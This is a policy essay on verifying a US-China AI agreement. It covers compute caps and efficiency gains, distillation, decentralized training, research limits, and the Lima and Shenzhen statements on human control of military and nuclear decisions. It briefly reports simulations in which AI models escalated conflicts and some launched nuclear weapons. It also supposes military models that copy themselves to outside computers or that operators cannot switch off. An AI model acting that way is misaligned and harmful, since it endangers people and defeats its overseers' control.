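The first declaration would be the hardest to check, because inspectors would have no earlier count to compare it with. In 1992 North Korea told international nuclear inspectors that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When they asked to see two more sites the next year, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chips leave no radioactive residue, so inspectors would have to rely on manufacturers' records, which are good for Nvidia's chips but much less certain for Huawei's.

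Many smuggled chips are probably at work in ordinary Chinese companies, and reselling them is legal in China, so Beijing could find a lot of them if it wanted to. But the register in the MIRI draft would include serial numbers. If it were filled in honestly, American prosecutors could use it to identify the smuggled chips and help work out who smuggled them. Chinese companies would therefore have a strong reason to leave those chips off the list, even if Beijing had no plan to cheat. Washington could remove that reason by promising not to seize the chips or prosecute anyone over them, but that would forgive the largest known evasion of its export controls, which few hawks would support.

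## Do efficiency gains defeat limits on computing power?

Even a limit high enough to enforce, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, restrains AI only while dangerous models need that much compute. Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. These gains also let a small, hidden cluster do work that previously required a large, visible one.

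A simple formula describes the decline:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

In 2024 the researcher Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023, estimated that the compute required for a given ability halves about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, the same ability would need one-eighth of the compute. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would then take 1.25 × 10²⁶, and a developer training it in 100 days would need about 36,000 H100s instead of 290,000. Meanwhile, a law-abiding developer that stayed exactly at the cap would get results that used to take eight times as much compute.

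### How fast does the requirement fall?

The eight-month figure is rough, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Most newer estimates show faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the computing requirement fell by a factor of four to eight a year, depending on which family of models it used and how it measured them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 or 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged the results. Its forecast for the following year was about 20, with a range of 2 to 200. In February 2026, Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his best guess was now a factor of 10 a year, and probably between 2 and 50.

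The last column of this table shows how long it would take before 10,000 hidden H100s, about the number that satellites might miss, could do in 100 days what requires 10²⁷ FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Wait until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 8 months | 1/8 | 39 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1/100 | 18 months |
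| 20 times | 2.8 months | 1/400 | 13 months |

No single row deserves much weight. The usual method is to pick a level of ability and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute, but there are often only a few. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies a 244-million-fold improvement per year. The statistical alternatives assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Ho concedes that correcting this could make one of his own estimates up to nine times slower. Developers also tune models to do well on the tests used in these estimates.

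Still, the hawks are right that a fixed cap cannot last. Even at the slowest rate of efficiency gains in the table, it would last a little over three years against a hidden cluster of that size. This is a serious objection to a permanent halt based on compute alone, but a weaker one to pacing, since the whole purpose of pacing might be to slow progress for a few years.

A cap would also remove much of current progress even if efficiency kept improving. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Combined with the eight-month halving time, that is equivalent to a 14-fold annual increase in compute, which a cap would cut to 2.8-fold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a cap would cut a 50-fold increase to a tenfold one. If each doubling counts equally, the cap removes about 60 percent of the growth in the first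 case and 40 percent in the second.

### Do the gains reach small projects?

Safety advocates could hope that efficiency gains appear mainly in very large training runs, which would leave a small secret project with little benefit. Some evidence supports this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements saved less than a factor of 10. Other improvements, taken from published research, added less than another factor of 10. By comparison, the 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

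Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. The larger was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this explanation is right, some of what looks like steady invention results from larger training runs, and would slow if an agreement stopped those runs from growing. Epoch AI converts the results into an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year, which would lengthen the wait in the table to about four years.

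The finding is much less reassuring about secret projects than about hobbyists. "Small" in these experiments means 10¹⁸ FLOP or less, and 1,000 H100s can do about 35,000 times that in a day. A hidden government cluster would therefore be large enough to get most of the benefit. The finding also depends on extending a trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance among the best models. Efficiency mattered far more among weaker models. The compute needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

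These studies may not conflict. The first mostly tested changes in design, while the second also measured gains from better training data, including data generated by other models. Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the measured progress. Together, the studies suggest that matching an existing model soon takes little compute, but that going beyond the best one still takes a great deal. A cap would then be better at delaying the first dangerous model than at stopping later models that match it.

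A long-lasting cap might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that people who never expected to get more compute might work harder on small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. The efficiency of small runs could therefore improve faster under an agreement than it has in the past.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

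Dodge and Hochberg, who think compute is unsuited to any ceiling, cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model came out in January 2025 and reportedly cost under $6 million to train, and Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in a day.

The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. That covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at about $294,000.

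The $6 million was an honest figure for a narrow set of costs, but many people took it for the cost of building a frontier AI company. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho calls many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated, though he credits DeepSeek with a real saving. His colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model that it nearly matched on some tests.

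The number of chips would worry an inspector more than the price. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, and satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size. But a company that has to invent its methods needs many more chips for experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu, two other Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A secret project could avoid some of those experiments by using published methods, such as DeepSeek's.

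The efficiency argument also weakens Dodge and Hochberg's case for denying China chips. If efficiency gains make it pointless to limit chips by treaty, they also make export controls less useful. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If the compute needed to match today's best model halves every eight months, it would fall about 180-fold in five years.

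### Copying a leader and passing one

Dodge and Hochberg also write that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, but they don't cite evidence. Training a new model on a strong model's answers is called distillation.

In 2026 the accusations became more specific. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Google alleged that an unnamed actor had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East. Both companies compete with the firms that would gain from distillation, and outsiders can't measure how much it has helped any Chinese model. But the amount of data could be large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, and that about 4 billion were enough to distill R1 into smaller models.

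Those smaller models are the best public evidence of what distillation can do. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a test of competition mathematics. Of the models trained on R1's answers, a somewhat smaller one scored 72.6 percent and a very small one 28.9 percent. Ho guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by several times, but less than tenfold. He adds that distilled models tend to do better on popular tests than in general use.

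Distillation gives a follower cheap access to what the leader's model can already do, but nothing beyond that. To go further, the follower needs its own research and training by trial and error, which take compute. The record so far fits this. In July 2026 Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot caught up very quickly, but Epoch AI has counted only American models at the frontier since 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how it did it. However, a follower that saves money on catching up can spend it on trying to get ahead.

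Under an agreement, distillation would mostly spread abilities that already existed when the agreement began. Developers could reduce this by offering their strongest models only to selected customers. Negotiators would also need to close a loophole, because the usual figure for a distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute spent on the larger model it learned from. A FLOP limit could include the compute used to generate the training data, although inspectors would have trouble tracing where a text file came from.

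### Training in many places

A limit on the number of chips at one site gives developers a reason to spread training across several. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 chips spread across 20 data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a much larger case, a single training run across 23 American sites linked by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The distance would add at most 5 percent to the training time and less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

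Each of those sites would draw at least 300 megawatts, so nobody could hide them. Splitting a run among them would get around a badly written rule, but not a limit on the run's total FLOP, wherever the chips are. Such a limit would not make a run spread across dozens of small sites any easier to find.

The other kind of distributed training uses ordinary internet connections, often with volunteers' computers. The chips in a training run normally have to exchange results constantly, and the internet is too slow for that. A method called DiLoCo lets each site work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, but it wastes some compute. Eight sites need about 1.5 times as much compute as one site for the same result, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one if the trend continued.

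Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest decentralized runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest frontier runs. They were growing 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubted that they would reach the frontier this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. For now, they pose little threat to a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. They are a bigger problem for the MIRI draft, which would require approval for runs at 10²² FLOP and ban them at 10²⁴. Internet runs had already passed the first threshold, and the largest were within a factor of two of the second.

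### Computing after the main run

Developers now do more of their computing after the main training run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In much of this further training, a model attempts many problems and the developer reinforces whatever worked. Most of the compute goes into running the model, which an inspector can mistake for ordinary service to customers. This work is also easy to spread across many machines. The startup Prime Intellect trained one of its models on attempts collected from more than 800 machines.

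A limit on single training runs would need to cover further training and count successive rounds together. Otherwise a developer could keep improving the same model in rounds that each fall just under the limit. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for further training.

Capability can rise without more training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can improve a finished model's results by giving it more compute when it runs. Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. But a developer that wanted to run a model with a dangerous amount of extra compute might need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Barnett therefore sees this as a reason to consider monitoring how people run models, as well as how they train them. A cheater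 could also do more with the same chips each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared the falling prices of open-weight models with the falling price of hardware and concluded that the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability drops about threefold a year.

### Lowering the limit or counting every chip

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve so that it keeps restricting the same capabilities, but a lower cap is harder to check. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, they would have to cut the cap tenfold every 27 months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, they would have to do so annually. A cap that began at 10²⁷ FLOP would then be at 10²⁵ in two years, well within the range where satellite monitoring becomes unreliable.

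Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters. The MIRI draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100 chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the exemption would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and about two after the second. MIRI's researchers say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

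Governments would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit. Respectable estimates of efficiency gains range from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so each side could find an expert to support the schedule it preferred. Ideally, a technical body would measure the rate by training small models with the latest methods and comparing them with models trained using older methods. That would cost little, but the body could test only methods that somebody had disclosed.

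Governments could instead cap the total number of chips. A cap would cover training, further training, experiments and everyday use, so a developer couldn't evade it by shifting work among them. It would also slow research, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. The MIRI draft would let its council limit annual chip production to enough for replacements and modest growth. A cap would cost the economy far more than a training limit, because hospitals and banks need chips too. Beijing would also have good reason to refuse, because a freeze would heavily favor the United States.

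### Could anyone check a limit on research?

Neither reply directly slows the improvement in methods, so the MIRI draft would also restrict research. Its Article VIII covers work that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities and the design of better AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, along with teaching, funding or publishing it. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. People would keep arguing over the boundary, because a method that makes a drug-discovery model cheaper to train may well work for a general one.

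There are precedents for restricting research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and in 1975 biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments. But someone who learned how to build an atomic bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, while someone who learns a better way to train AI needs only chips, which the draft would leave in use all over the world.

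MIRI's researchers propose to check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and regular interviews with the people who have the necessary skills. They estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these people. Inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

This might work fairly well in open laboratories and declared data centers. It would work badly elsewhere, because early research often needs very little compute. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017, and its main model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. That is less than 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring, so monitors would have missed one of the most important advances of the past decade. Ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones, so researchers would still need large tests, which are easier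 to detect. But a government could save its ideas until it was ready to break the agreement openly.

Barnett thinks classified programs pose another difficulty. A country that won't let inspectors into its military data centers is unlikely to let them question its military scientists. He is somewhat reassured by the small number of top researchers, since a government could hardly recruit many of them without somebody noticing. Recruitment will reveal less if AI systems take over the research. The best remaining check would then be to find the chips running those systems.

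Limits on publication are much easier to check, since published papers are public. They might also help a lot, because a secret project would have to discover for itself what it can now read in those papers. But the United States would have great difficulty imposing them. American courts have never settled whether the government may suppress privately developed nuclear secrets. The government sued a magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on papers about training language models would face the same legal challenge from thousands of academics. China already censors what its scientists publish and would not have this problem, which a hawk could fairly call another asymmetry.

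The hawks are largely right about secret research, and the draft concedes that advances in methods could undermine the agreement. Without effective research limits, a compute cap only gives governments more time, and it gives them less the longer they wait to adopt it.

### Testing what models can do

A government could avoid the efficiency problem by limiting models' abilities directly. Developers would test each model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, and stop if it passed a certain level, regardless of how much compute it had taken.

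The tests are not yet good enough to rely on that heavily. Barnett notes that they often miss important abilities, and that nobody can reliably translate a score into a level of risk. Testing also comes after at least some of the training, when a dangerous model may already exist. The files of a leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so a government could never prove that it had deleted every copy. A cheater would also not submit its secret model for testing.

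Tests would be more useful for deciding when to lower a compute cap. If they showed that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do what had required 10²⁶ a year earlier, both governments would know that the limit was out of date. They would need to share the result quickly, which could be hard because a Chinese laboratory that reported such a saving would be telling the Americans, who have far more chips, that it was possible to get ten times as much from each chip.

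## What did the November 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions show?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Safety advocates cite the statement as evidence that the two governments can agree about AI even while competing. Hawks tend to reply that it doesn't count as evidence because it was easy to agree to.

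### How the promise came about

American officials had wanted a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons for at least 17 months before the November 2024 statement. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed several joint steps for the five main nuclear powers, according to *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023). One was to keep a "human in the loop" in the command and use of nuclear weapons, meaning that a person must take part before a system acts. In the same speech, Sullivan complained that China had not joined serious arms control talks and would not disclose the size of its arsenal.

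Three of the five, the United States, Britain and France, had already pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Daryl Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such agreements. The United States put the idea into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it that November so it would not keep other countries from joining. It is unclear which countries objected, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

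Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, the same month. Newspapers had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the two sides agreed only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's senior foreign affairs official. Lawfare suggests that Beijing saw little to gain because the United States had already bound itself, and so was conceding nothing new. People also tend to value an offer less when it comes from a rival.

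In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge, according to The Japan Times (2024). Later that month, after the Geneva talks on AI, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, suggested discussing human control of nuclear weapons in the next round. China then suspended its separate nuclear talks with Washington because of a dispute over Taiwan. In September about 60 of the 100 countries at a Seoul conference on military AI adopted a nonbinding "blueprint" that included the pledge, but China declined, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

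Two months later, Xi agreed to it in Lima. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, and he suggested asking Beijing. He added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The wording may partly explain why Beijing accepted the Lima promise but not the Seoul blueprint. The blueprint covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as Fortune (2024) quoted it, while the Lima promise covers only the decision to use them. Beijing may also have disliked joining a long document from a conference hosted by an American ally, or it may have wanted to give Biden something at their last meeting.

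### What each government published

Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the two presidents did not sign a joint document. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." That sentence doesn't mention AI, but the sentences before and after it do.

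Beijing published two accounts on 17 November. The first was China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later came the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which was closer to the American version:

| Subject | White House | First Chinese account | Second Chinese account |
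|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need | They "stressed" the need | They "affirmed" the need |
| Dealing with AI risks and making AI safer | Included | Absent | Included |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Included | Absent | Included |

The differences hardly matter, because on nuclear weapons both Chinese accounts match the American one almost word for word. Officials had very probably negotiated the sentence in advance. The accounts show what Xi agreed to, so there is no need to rely on an American official's memory.

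### What "human control" leaves open

Neither government explained what it meant by human control. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a May 2024 study of the five nuclear powers, found that all five endorsed keeping humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far they agreed on what that meant.

One could argue that the Lima promise allows a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, because a human would still make the final decision to launch. Moscow built Perimeter in the 1980s for a war in which the country's leaders had died. If the leaders had switched it on, and it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. But those officers would be relying on a machine to determine that their country was under attack and its leaders were gone.

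The promise also doesn't cover early warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Human control worked only because Petrov doubted the computer. Kimball worries about automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment. A modern AI system might make fewer mistakes than the Soviet satellites, but an officer who had seen it be right many times would find it harder to overrule.

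Decision support is a third gap. Kimball describes a president with minutes to respond, choosing from a list of targets that an algorithm has drawn up. In early 2024, researchers who put five AI models through simulated conflicts found that the models tended to escalate and that some launched nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may behave quite differently. Either way, a government could use an AI model to advise its leaders without breaking the Lima promise, as long as a person gave the order to launch.

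The 2022 Western pledge is stronger here because it covers "informing" the decision as well as making it. Lima's narrower wording probably suited both militaries. The 2024 study found that all five nuclear powers see value in AI for early warning and decision support. In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission.

The published accounts also contain nothing about inspections, penalties, or a date for the two sides to discuss how to carry out the promise. Kimball reports that the major nuclear powers have still not held sustained talks on the subject.

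### How good a test was it?

The Lima promise is useful evidence of Chinese good faith to the extent that it required Beijing to give something up, was specific, could be checked and has lasted.

The statement required the two countries to give up very little militarily. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. A year earlier, Joe Wang, a former official on the National Security Council staff, had predicted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to such a pledge. Dictators may be especially willing, since they rarely like to delegate the decision to start a war. The United States gave up nothing, because Biden had already prohibited using AI to get around nuclear launch procedures in an October 2024 memorandum (GZERO Media's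 *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

The statement required some diplomatic sacrifice from Beijing. In January 2026 Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, explained that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a separate agreement with Washington would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. The sacrifice was probably modest, since by May 2026 Russia was telling other governments that human judgment plays a decisive role in its own nuclear forces. Still, Beijing got nothing on chips in return. Xi used the opening of the Lima meeting to attack American export controls, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported, and Biden defended them.

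The promise could become harder for China to keep. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving toward a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the first enemy warheads land. Such a policy would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide, which would make automation more tempting.

The promise is more specific than most diplomatic language about AI because it singles out one decision. But "human control" is vague enough that a government could automate almost everything leading up to that decision and truthfully say it had complied.

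Checking compliance is close to impossible at present. The software runs inside some of the most secret systems either country owns, and an inspector who approved it could not know what the operators would install later. Kimball proposes keeping AI early-warning systems physically disconnected from the systems that launch weapons. That would help a little, because inspectors can confirm a missing cable more easily than missing code, but neither government has offered to let the other inspect its systems this way.

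In the two years since the promise was made, neither government has renounced it or publicly accused the other of breaking it. The lack of accusations is weak evidence of compliance, because nobody outside could detect a violation. It is mildly encouraging that the United States has not renounced the promise, since Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance that Trump would keep it. In its 2026 report to the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration committed itself to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases". Kimball's list of national commitments includes this one and the Russian one, but for China it includes only the Lima accounts. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming human control and putting it into practice. Beijing would give up little by publishing such a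 policy, and doing so would make the promise much more specific.

### A first step or a class of one?

Sullivan disputes that the promise was easy to get. He writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" and that Beijing is habitually skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Getting one sentence, he says, took more than a year of negotiation. He thinks the statement proved that the two countries can manage a danger together while competing hard. USIP, a US institute that studies conflict, counted it among the notable results of the Lima meeting and noted that China had never made such a statement before.

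Advocates can also credit the Geneva talks of May 2024, which may well have helped. The White House account presents the leaders' statements on AI as building on a "candid and constructive dialogue". But American officials had been asking for this promise for almost a year before the Geneva meeting, and Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results. His private conversations with Wang Yi probably deserve at least as much of the credit.

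McGuire calls the promise sensible and important, but says nuclear launch is "likely a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which Washington and Beijing would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He also denies that the promise is a template for agreements that would constrain how China develops AI.

He is mostly right about the template, and Sullivan's account supports his view. If it took over a year to get a promise that required giving up almost nothing, one that requires giving up a lot could take much longer, or never come. Delay is also a bigger problem for a compute cap. In the 17 months between Sullivan's speech and the Lima meeting, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about fourfold if it halves every eight months, and about 25-fold if it falls tenfold a year. A cap that negotiators set at the start would be badly out of date by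 the time the leaders approved it.

"Class of one" seems too strong, though. There are probably several such promises, all of which would require the two governments to give up little. McGuire is thinking of military advantages, but there are other things that no government wants an AI system to do. Neither government would gain much from a military model that could copy itself to outside computers or that its own operators could not switch off. A promise to prevent those things would require about as little sacrifice as the Lima promise, and it would bear more directly on loss of control.

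### China's positions on military AI

China generally endorses principles about military AI but avoids detailed commitments. At UN talks in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. The weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, for example, and able to learn and expand its abilities in unexpected ways. In 2021 China published a position paper that urged countries to treat military AI prudently. In February 2023 it joined a short, general call to action at the first conference on responsible military AI, in The Hague, but it later declined the more detailed Seoul blueprint. In December 2023 it abstained when 152 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

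A hawk can fairly see a pattern here, and Lima fits it, because Xi accepted a one-sentence statement of principle soon after his government had turned down a longer text. But the United States has moved closer to the Chinese position. It voted for the 2023 resolution and adopted the Seoul blueprint, yet both countries declined to sign the declaration at the third conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kimball says the second Trump administration has let diplomacy on the subject stall while trying to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons.

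### The understanding in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had extended the principle well beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne quotes him describing the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
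- No "major military operation" should begin without a human's involvement.

These are very different commitments. Taken literally, the first would rule out equipment that both navies already have, such as guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. Neither military is likely to give those up. The third would change almost nothing, since no country starts a major operation without people deciding to. "Involvement" is also weaker than the "control" promised in Lima, because a technician who only watches a screen is involved without being in control. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but didn't specify them.

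The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's English report, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's own remark and does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese account repeats the remark and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence, but does not mention military AI either.

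Xi's sentence does not contradict Bessent. If AI must always remain under human control, military AI presumably must too, and Bessent may have honestly summarized a conversation that covered more than Xinhua reported. He had arrived with the subject in mind. According to ChinaTechNews, he said in his speech on 10 November that he expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. Xi may also have made a general remark that the Americans took as a specific promise.

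In May 2026 Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response", Arms Control Today reported. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

Both governments can confirm an agreement when they want to. After the September summit, they published nearly identical sentences on the AI dialogue and the incident channel within about a day of each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set those sentences side by side. The two governments have published no matching text on military AI since Shenzhen. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

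For now, the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's description of a conversation. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and a sentence on military AI would be an obvious thing to include. If Beijing published the same sentence, McGuire's "class of one" would have a second member, although a promise limited to "major" operations would again require very little sacrifice.

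### What Lima can tell anyone about a compute cap

The Lima promise and a compute cap differ in almost every respect that matters for predicting Chinese behavior:

| | Lima promise | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each side | Almost none so far | Almost none, or very high if it covers every military decision | High |
| Specific? | One decision, but "control" has no definition | No, there are three versions | Yes, a number |
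| Could outsiders check? | No | No | Probably, with inspectors and records |
| Has it lasted? | Two years without a known breach | Too early to tell | Untried |

China has therefore shown that it will make a promise that requires it to give up little and that nobody can check. A cap would require it to give up much more, but inspectors could check compliance fairly well, because a building that uses as much power as a small city is easier to monitor than software in a bunker. The Lima statement therefore doesn't establish either that Beijing would honor a cap or that a cap would be impossible to verify.

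A bit of probability shows how little an easy promise should change anyone's mind. Suppose an American official starts with a belief p that Beijing sincerely wants to restrain dangerous AI. Let a be the chance that a sincere government would make a given promise, and b the chance that an insincere one would. After Beijing makes the promise, the official should believe:

chance that Beijing is sincere = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

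If the official initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government is sincere, and a sincere government would make the Lima promise 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 80 percent, the promise should raise that estimate only to about 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give much the same result, because both kinds of government would probably agree. A firm refusal would have been more informative, lowering the estimate to about 18 percent under the same assumptions.

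Suppose Beijing let foreign inspectors into its largest AI data centers. If a sincere government would do that half the time and an insincere one only 10 percent of the time, the same official's belief that Beijing is sincere should rise from 30 to 68 percent. Neither Beijing nor Washington has made such an offer, and a Chinese official who made the same calculation about the Americans would have learned just as little from the Lima statement.

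The Lima statement is better evidence on the more modest question of whether the two governments can finish a negotiation about AI at all. They took more than a year, but they finished even though China had suspended the nuclear talks, an American election had just changed who would be in charge, and Xi was complaining about chips at the same meeting. Some hawks expect Beijing to make any AI agreement conditional on concessions over Taiwan or export controls, but it did not do so here. It might be less accommodating about a limit that constrained its own laboratories.

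## How much undetected cheating could an agreement survive?

Inspectors would not find every hidden AI chip in China, so Washington would have to decide how much cheating it could tolerate. Governments have faced the same question about nuclear weapons and have rarely demanded perfect detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, accepts that it may miss a few grams of separated plutonium, but it aims to notice within about a month if a country diverts 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

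The best-known American version of this standard comes from Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator who had spent much of his career warning about Soviet power. In 1988 he told the Senate that verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, verification can be effective even if inspectors miss small violations or take a while to detect a large one. Allan Krass, a physicist who studied verification, described the same idea from the cheater's side, saying that a cheater benefits only if the violation is big enough to matter militarily and stays secret until the cheater uses the new weapons.

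Hawks who reject AI limits seem to apply a stricter standard. If frontier AI brings a decisive advantage, a single undetected project could settle the contest, and Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead suggests this view. McGuire is harder to classify. He calls any agreement impossible to verify, but he also expects that China would be much more likely to comply if it were far enough behind, because it would fear that better AI would let Washington detect cheating and retaliate. That expectation is close to Nitze's standard, with a large US lead making up for imperfect inspection.

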